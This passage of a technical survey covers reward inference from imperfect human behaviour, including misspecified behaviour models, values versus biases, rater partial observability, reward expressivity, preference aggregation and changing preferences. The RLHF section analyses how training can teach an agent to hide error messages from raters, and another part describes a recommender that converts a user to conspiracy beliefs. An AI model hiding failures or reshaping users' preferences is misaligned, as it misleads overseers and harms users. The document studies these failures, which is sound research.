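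In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to infer a reward parameter $\theta$ in the same range. The person is Boltzmann-rational unless $\theta$ is below 0.001, in which case they strongly overweight a tiny interval around the number they picked. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. But it makes the recorded choice strong evidence that $\theta$ is below 0.001, which the learner misses. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the data exactly.

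Their positive result bounds the average error in the reward by the error in the model. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where the right-hand average runs over the states the person visits. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee.

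The bound requires that a single set of parameters fits the data best and that the model of behaviour is strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least $c$ as the parameters change. Roughly, the second assumption means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate rises. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates strong log-concavity, but argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

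The constants can be large. In the two rooms, with the gap $r_B - r_A$ as the only unknown, $2/c$ is about 10 if the gap lies between −1 and 1, and about 300 if it lies between −5 and 5. Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 0.40 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.901. By comparison, the divergence between going to B 73% of the time and choosing at random is 0.11. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but in this case it is of little use unless that factor is almost exact.

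Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions. They argue that most real problems do not have a unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They add that the measure of error, squared distance between parameters, can be small for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged most of this. They set ambiguity aside as a separate problem and suggested that future work use better measures of similarity between rewards.

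Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious error. A preference of 0.01 for B and a preference of 0.01 for A have a squared distance of 0.0004 but a STARC distance of 1. The STARC distance is large because an agent pursuing the wrong preference would do the opposite of what the person wants. But a person with such a weak preference would hardly mind, which the squared distance captures. The uniqueness assumption is harder to defend for value learning, because it rules out cases where different rewards produce the same behaviour, and those cases are what make errors in the discount factor and transition function dangerous.

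The experiments by Hong and colleagues give limited support to their optimism. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or discounted the future too steeply. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the assumed policy. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate the players, the reward error fell, with no sign of a sudden failure. But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left the learner few ways to mistake a bias for a preference.

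### Simulated people with known biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested a wider range of biases. It used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Each bias changes one part of a rational planner's calculation. For example, an optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted planner ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps.

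In 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards, a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour did very badly. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior beliefs. The choice of model affected the results far more than the bias did. One of the grid worlds shows how the wrong model misleads the learner. A short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that they do not want the larger one very much.

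In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

A learner that models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they merged similarly under all four, and the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those whose reward gave the most weight to speed left the road to overtake, and the probability rose to 50%. This advantage depends on an accurate model of the driver, which the researchers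 had because they programmed the simulated drivers themselves.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

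Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava, with 24 cases for each of five kinds of error, and compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved if it had known the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the robot usually found an equally good route despite its mistake, but the average losses were very different. Losses were worst when the robot and the person each had options that the other lacked, and the best option was one that only the robot considered. These losses could be ten times the highest loss from similar kinds of error.

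Some errors cancel on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from either of two sets of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. The robot then gains from one mistake what it loses from the opposite one. Real errors are unlikely to be this symmetrical, since people overlook options for systematic reasons.

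In another simulation, the person had a more realistic bias and considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because they took the word "goal" to mean the end of the task. Even the best of these routes was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and had rejected it. Its inferences were so poor that it lost 0.666, where reaching the goal was worth 2. It was also less certain than it should have been, with entropy 0.614 higher than when it assumed the correct options.

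### How much the worst cases predict

The theorems concern what a designer can guarantee, so good results do not refute them. Their most alarming claim, that an arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the reward, seems a poor guide to ordinary performance. That claim relies on people with enormous hidden potentials or almost no preferences. Small errors did only small damage in the experiments by Hong and colleagues.

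The exact conditions in the table are a better guide. They imply that an error is harmless if it makes a person uniformly more or less careful, but can be harmful if it distorts some choices more than others. Short-sightedness and overlooked options distort choices unevenly, and they caused bad inferences even though nobody designed them to defeat the learner. The main practical danger is therefore large, systematic biases that the model leaves out.

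The experiments may still make IRL look safer than it would be for learning human values. Hong and colleagues had one unknown reward parameter, Freedman and colleagues had two, and Chan and colleagues had three in their random environments. A reward that expressed human values would need many more, so a learner could mistake a bias for a preference in more ways. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of data and optimising in ways that allow for errors in the reward. The results of Chan and colleagues suggest that identifying which biases people have is also worthwhile, even if nobody can measure their exact strength.

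## Telling values apart from biases and false beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot separate a person's values from their biases using behaviour alone, however much of it the learner observes. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns that reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, errors and biases. The learner observes only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same one.

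### Four explanations of one policy

Suppose someone in the two rooms always goes to B and stays there. Each row of the table explains this perfectly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: earns the highest total it can | 1 for ending a step in B, 0 for A |
| Perverse: earns the lowest total it can | −1 for ending a step in B, 0 for A |
| Indifferent: goes to B whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
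| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for choosing "move" in A or "stay" in B, 0 for other choices |

A machine built to help this person would take them to B if it accepted the rational explanation and keep them in A if it accepted the perverse one. Under the indifferent explanation it would have no reason to do either. The greedy explanation uses the reward that failed in the crossed-wires case.

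Behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because an indifferent planner would behave the same way under all of them. Choosing a cautious policy does not prevent large losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half of the largest possible. If each choice in the two rooms can earn between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 20, so every policy loses at least 10 under some reward function.

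Watching the person in a second environment helped when the learner knew the behavioural model, but it does not help here. Minimising a negated reward is the same as maximising the original, so the rational and perverse explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue as follows:

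1. Applying a planner to a reward produces the policy. A program for any correct pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short addition also turns a program for the policy into an indifferent or greedy pair. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its perverse twin, so the twins are about equally simple.
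4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it contains judgements about bias that the policy does not settle.

The claim that degenerate pairs are simple depends on the programming language. In a language where the character "0" stood for the reasonable pair, that pair would be the simplest. But designing such a language would require already knowing which pair is reasonable. A more serious limitation is that "about as simple" allows a fixed difference in length. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a degenerate pair that needed 10 more bits than the reasonable one would start out about 1,000 times less probable. Simplicity could therefore still favour the reasonable pair, unless that pair is more complex.

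Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim only as a conjecture. In a building with 1,000 rooms, "get to B as fast as possible" is much shorter than a list of 1,000 actions. If human behaviour came from a similarly simple planner and reward, the reasonable pair would be among the simplest, and an indifferent pair would be the same program with a few extra instructions. They argue that people are not like this. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each offer was bias. They also note that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. This is good evidence that such judgements contain information that is not in the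 behaviour. They also argue that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, but this is weaker evidence, because nobody has been able to search for the shortest program that describes a person.

The argument about perverse twins does not depend on the conjecture. A programming language with a built-in command for maximising might make the rational pair slightly shorter, but one with a command for minimising would instead shorten the perverse pair. Any difference in length comes from the choice of language, so simplicity gives no independent reason to think that people want what they pursue.

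Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair still scores well if the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but a learner could combine two of them, using one in some states and the other in the rest.

### Assumptions and evidence from outside behaviour

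People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, much as David Hume argued that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Even the mild assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the perverse explanation in the two rooms.

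More data and faster computers can't replace such assumptions, since the learner in this argument already knows the policy perfectly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, also credit Paul Christiano's 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* with the point that even infinite data leave alternative explanations. Predicting behaviour is a different problem, because more data and computation do help with it.

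Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against a very confident opponent, Bob, and has a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that her hand is probably best. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards. These two rewards are exact opposites, but either would lead her to call. If an observer could see that Alice based her decision on the odds and not on Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more plausible. But the observer would have to know which part of Alice's brain represents the odds, and nobody can yet read a brain that way.

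Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so a learner that uses it has to assume that she is honest and knows her own motives.

### Modelling temptation and ignorance

One way to supply assumptions is to list the biases people are likely to have and infer the strength of those biases together with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise would predict the smoking well and infer that the person values it.

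Hyperbolic discounting can make people abandon their own plans. If a person values a reward in $d$ days at $1/(1+d)$ of its immediate value, they prefer \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55 to them today. But they also prefer \$110 in 31 days (worth \$3.44 today) to \$100 in 30 days (worth \$3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the \$100. "Naive" people do not foresee this change, while "sophisticated" people plan around it.

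One test environment is a small town with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. A naive person who prefers the café takes the shortest route to it, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated person with the same preference takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The algorithm being tested uses such walks to jointly infer how much the person values each place, which places they believe are open, how strongly they discount future rewards, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are.

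In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two of three trips and took the long route to the café on the other. The algorithm put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%, whereas a version that didn't account for temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this could have been an even split. In another test, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single trip. The algorithm and the participants had the same top three explanations, and both gave more weight to false beliefs and simple preferences than to temptation.

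These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They cannot show that either the model or the people are right, because the person on the map was invented and the model was judged against other people's opinions. The model also covers only the biases its designers thought to include.

### Learning the planner itself

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which narrows the possibilities but still allows the perverse explanation. They therefore tried two further assumptions:

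- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it is given, and then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others.
- **People are close to optimal.** The network starts as an optimal planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. The 12 kinds included hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and people who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of them also chose with random noise. The table shows the reward earned by an agent that planned optimally for the inferred rewards.

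| Method | Average share of the maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Fixed Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| Fixed optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Learned planner with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The planner in the last row predicted behaviour best, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. When the demonstrator was optimal, this planner predicted 72% of the demonstrator's moves in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the planner that started from optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives us reason to expect this failure, which means that accurate prediction is not a good test of whether a model has found someone's values.

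Every method in the table used the same kind of neural network, which planned imperfectly. With an optimal demonstrator, inference through an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that was given some rewards. The exact planner also did better than both learned planners for every biased demonstrator without noise, but with noise it could recover less than 10% of the reward. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers should combine learning with what psychologists know about biases.

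### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they are new to something. A viewer, for example, may not yet know which films they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not the resulting rewards. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

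If the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can do almost as well as the person by always predicting that the person's latest choice is the best. If the person loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 choices, with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's predictions lose at most 101. But no algorithm is guaranteed to find how strong the person's preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and someone who strongly prefers them may both end up watching only thrillers.

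If the person instead becomes Boltzmann-rational with the right reward, the observer can recover the whole reward, up to a constant, from how often they choose each option. Suppose someone chooses between A and B at random 100 times and then chooses B 73% of the time. The inferred reward gap between A and B is about 0.47 after 200 choices and 0.99 after 10,000, because the random choices become a smaller share of the data.

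In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer a learner's current, possibly mistaken, beliefs about rewards. The learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options, and picks an option more often if they think it is better or are unsure about it. An observer can calculate exactly how much better the learner believes one option is than another if the observer knows the exact probability of each choice, the formula linking beliefs to choices, the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards.

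This calculation becomes unreliable once the person has nearly settled on one option. In a version with two equally uncertain options, raising the probability of choosing the favourite from 73% to 73.9% increases the believed gap from 1.23 to 1.28, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the gap from 4.65 to 6.18. Observations are therefore most useful while the person is still trying things out. Even then, the method recovers only the person's beliefs about the rewards, and someone who gave up on an option after two bad experiences may have been wrong about it.

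### Values from several imperfect people

Some people never learn to act optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several such people who share a reward function. Someone has to specify how far each person's total reward may fall short of the best possible total. The algorithm then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit.

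Suppose the rewards for ending a step in A and in B are nonnegative and sum to 1. One person goes to B 73% of the time and loses at most 0.27 per step. A could still be worth more than B, but by at most 0.37. Another person goes to B 90% of the time and loses at most 0.1 per step, which lowers this limit to 0.11. Adding more people can only narrow the set of possible rewards, but as in Ng and Russell's method, it can never rule out that A and B are worth the same.

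Kim and colleagues prove that, apart from such ambiguities, the method can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. For this to work, the demonstrators must together cover enough kinds of behaviour, and the stated limits must be nearly exact. Maximum entropy and ranking methods can retain a fixed error on data where the new method's error becomes arbitrarily small. However, the stated limits are normative assumptions, and if an analyst underestimates how badly someone did, the algorithm may discard the true reward.

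### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person may also choose badly because they have false beliefs. Like short-sightedness, this can sometimes make their values easier to infer. In one of Chan and colleagues' environments, a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that yes-or-no decisions reveal preferences more easily when the facts are less certain. A doctor who treats patients as soon as the chance of a disease reaches 10% must consider a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor's decisions would not reveal this.

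These inferences require the learner to know what the person believed. Standard RLHF assumes that raters know everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can go wrong when raters see only part of what happened.

In the simplest example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another 1. The rater sees only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear in it, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

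| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True total | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

If installation succeeds half the time, trying with errors shown is worth 3.5 on average, and the rater's estimate is also 3.5. Trying with errors hidden is worth only 3, but the rater's average estimate is 4.5. RLHF with unlimited comparisons will therefore train the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though the agent need not intend to deceive anyone. The rater's estimate after an empty log is $1-6q$, where $q$ is their suspicion that the agent hid a failure, so hiding a failure raises that estimate whenever $1-6q$ is above −4. The incentive disappears only if the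 rater is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. The best policy is not to try, which is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the rater prefers it, so the agent learns to make attempts that usually fail in order to avoid suspicion of a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

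They prove that whenever what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, and RLHF rejects every truly optimal policy, the policies it prefers must show at least one of these problems. For any policy,

$$\text{estimated value} = \text{true value} + \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}.$$

If a policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse, they must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best one. The same problem affects DPO, which learns from the same judgements. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite evidence from experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which language models led raters with limited time or expertise to overestimate the models' answers and programs.

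### Modelling what the rater believes

A learner given the rater's beliefs could interpret each judgement as a response to what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, giving the algorithm their exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four test cases, while the version that modelled beliefs chose the best policy in three.

The remaining failure was the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the ratings, but so does 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would suppress errors even though the model of the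 rater was correct.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings do determine the true totals up to a constant, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals. But ratings alone are not enough to identify the beliefs, which is the planner problem with beliefs in place of biases. For example, a rater who is 50% sure of a hidden failure and thinks it lowers the total by 6 gives an empty log the same estimate as one who is 75% sure and thinks it lowers the total by 4. A visible failure lowers the total by 5, so the first rater wants the agent to show its errors and the second would prefer that it hide them.

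It is also unrealistic to suppose that a rater assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. If $\lambda(\xi)$ lists the features that a piece of behaviour $\xi$ really has, $\epsilon(o)$ lists those the rater believes are present after observing $o$, and $R$ lists how much the rater values each feature, then

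$$\text{true value} = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \epsilon(o)\cdot R.$$

Suppose a rater gives a valid program a score of 1 without noticing its security flaw. The learner can infer that validity is worth 1, but it can't infer the value of a flaw, because a reward that favours flaws would fit the score just as well. If the rater also gives a score of −4 to a valid program with a flaw they do notice, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −5. It can then correct the value of the first program to −4, although the rater never found its flaw.

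In general, the scores determine the true values if the feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the lists the rater believed they saw. Raters can therefore be wrong about many examples, as long as they recognise each important feature often enough and the learner knows when they did, but a flaw that no rater recognises remains a problem.

The learner also needs to know which features the rater cares about, or have a suitable substitute for them. Lang and Forré prove that a different set of features works if the learner's model leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of true values and scores that the rater's model allows. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of large AI models, since interpretability researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate many of these representations into concepts that people understand.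 This is so far only a proposal, and it would also require an AI model that represents the rater's mistaken beliefs as well as the truth.

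## Whether human values fit in one reward function

Every method so far assumes that a true reward exists and that the learner only has to find it. But people might want something that no reward function can express, disagree with one another, or change their minds. In these cases, the learner will still return a reward function, which may give no sign of the problem.

### Goals that no reward expresses

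A reward function scores each step separately. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a function cannot express some goals. One example is the goal of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

The two rooms allow a smaller version. Suppose the person wants a predictable agent, which either stays every time or moves every time, and does not mind which. Going to A and staying there is then unacceptable, because it mixes the two actions, and so is going to B and staying there. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, every possible reward function satisfies

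$$\tfrac12\big[J(\text{go to A}) + J(\text{go to B})\big] = 0.95\,J(\text{never move}) + 0.05\,J(\text{always move}),$$

because both sides contain the same steps with the same discounted frequencies. The left side is the average of the two unacceptable policies, and the right side is a weighted average of the two acceptable ones. At least one unacceptable policy must therefore do as well as the worse of the acceptable ones, so no reward can rank both acceptable policies above the others.

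Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the results are weak evidence of how often human goals lack a matching reward.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three kinds of goals that people plausibly have. For goals with several objectives, they prove that a reward can express a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a nursing robot has a patient in each of two rooms, and its owner wants the patient who gets less attention to get as much as possible. Always moving between the rooms gives each patient an average total of 5, while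 settling in one room gives one patient 10 and the other 0. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, always moving is worth $5w_A + 5w_B$, which can never exceed the larger of $10w_A$ and $10w_B$, so no weights rank it above settling in either room, as the owner would.

The designer could reward the robot for moving, which would make it alternate between the patients. Any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function. But training often ends before the robot learns the optimal policy, and a robot that moved with probability one half at each step would serve both patients equally well on average while earning only half as much reward.

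Caution about risk causes a similar difficulty. Someone may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that grows more slowly as the total rises. If utility is the square root of the total, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.2 and the gamble 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward function can produce totals that match such a utility for all possible histories. The value of the next gain would have to depend on how much the agent had already earned.

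A goal can also concern what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started. For this goal, the reward should penalise going through the door from A to B only if the door locks behind the robot. A designer who knows whether the door locks can write a suitable reward, but no single reward works for both buildings. This also makes it harder to use a learned reward in a new environment.

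### Richer states and their cost

One reply is that these examples leave too much out of the state. If the state also records the agent's previous action, a reward of 1 for repeating that action makes the agent stick to its first choice. Recording the total reward earned so far would similarly let the reward function make the agent cautious about risk.

Some counterexamples are also less serious than they look. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one from Abel and colleagues that requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. It matters little if a reward function cannot express such a preference.

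Richer states make learning harder, though, because the more a reward function can express, the more ambiguity the learner has to resolve. An agent with two actions has more than a million possible action histories after 20 steps, and a learner would have to infer how the person values them. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the extreme case, where a utility function can depend in any way on a whole course of events. A function that gives 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else then explains their behaviour perfectly.

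Designers can also replace rewards with another kind of objective. Specialised algorithms already exist for some goals that combine several objectives or include caution about risk. Temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach B", can express some rankings that rewards cannot. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, when nothing is random, temporal logic only sorts policies into those that meet the condition and those that do not. In that case it cannot rank three policies as good, middling and bad, though a reward often can.

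### One reward for people who disagree

RLHF usually pools the judgements of many raters and fits one reward to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison with another option. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

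Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a brief answer first, a plain detailed one second and a technical one third. The other 40 rank the plain detailed answer first, the technical one second and the brief one third.

| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against plain | Wins against technical | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
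| Technical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers the brief answer to each of the others, but the fitted reward scores the plain one highest. If the developer had left out the technical answer, the brief one would have scored highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count is known for failing in this way to pick an option that beats every other head to head.

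If 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer one answer and the other 40 strongly prefer another, the minority's choice might be better overall. Comparisons don't record how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information. If the other 20% gain 10, showing it raises average utility by 1.2, but if they gain only 2, showing it lowers the average by 0.4. In both cases, 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, and so does the fitted reward. No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data.

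The fitted ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The grant information breaks this condition because a few people care about it far more than the rest. Giving less weight to intense preferences can be an advantage, since it keeps a small group of fanatics from deciding the outcome.

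Raters who apply different criteria cause the same problem as raters with different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons, half of which judged answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of that range. This lowered the rate to 13% but also reduced accuracy about helpfulness by two percentage points.

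Real raters, unlike those in the grant example, make mistakes, which again give some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far this helps. In their model, people value each answer between 0 and 1, and each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own with reliability $\beta$. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

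$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

however many people take part. With $\beta = 10$, this is about 5, so people may get only a fifth of the average value they could have had.

Suppose 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special answer's average value is 0.048, compared with 0.0095 for each other answer. But every comparison splits evenly, so no method can find the special answer from these comparisons.

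RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. If the policy may move any distance from the starting model, their worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most in proportion to its square. If that distance is restricted, distortion can grow exponentially, but the proof uses comparisons dominated by an answer that the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons match the starting model's own answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which fits no reward, does reach the limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups of users rather than only for the whole population.

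Recording who made each judgement helps, but the learner must then work out whom to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a reliability $\alpha_k$, which is negative for someone who consistently favours the worse option. Rater $k$ prefers option 1 with probability $\sigma\big(\alpha_k(r_1 - r_2)\big)$, so each rater's choices depend only on the product of reliability and the reward difference. If the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the reward up to a constant, its scale and its sign. Fixing the largest reliability at 1 or −1 settles the scale but not the sign. If three raters favour B and one favours A, either the one or the three could be saboteurs.

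The algorithm in the paper relies on most raters being reliable. In simulations it recovered the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and in none with one reliable rater and three adversaries. The model also assumes that all raters judge by the same reward. The algorithm cannot distinguish a rater who sincerely wants the opposite of the majority from a saboteur, so it would reverse that person's votes and count them in the majority's favour. Raters who misreport on purpose complicate this further.

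### Preferences that change

A single person can disagree with their past or future self, and an AI system can influence what the future self values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving each version of the person a separate reward function. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. If a recommender adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after one conspiracy theory, 0 after two and 100 after three, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

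This seems plainly wrong, but the same numbers could describe exercise classes that Bob hates at first and comes to love. The mathematics therefore cannot determine whether his earlier or his later preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
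| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better than that |
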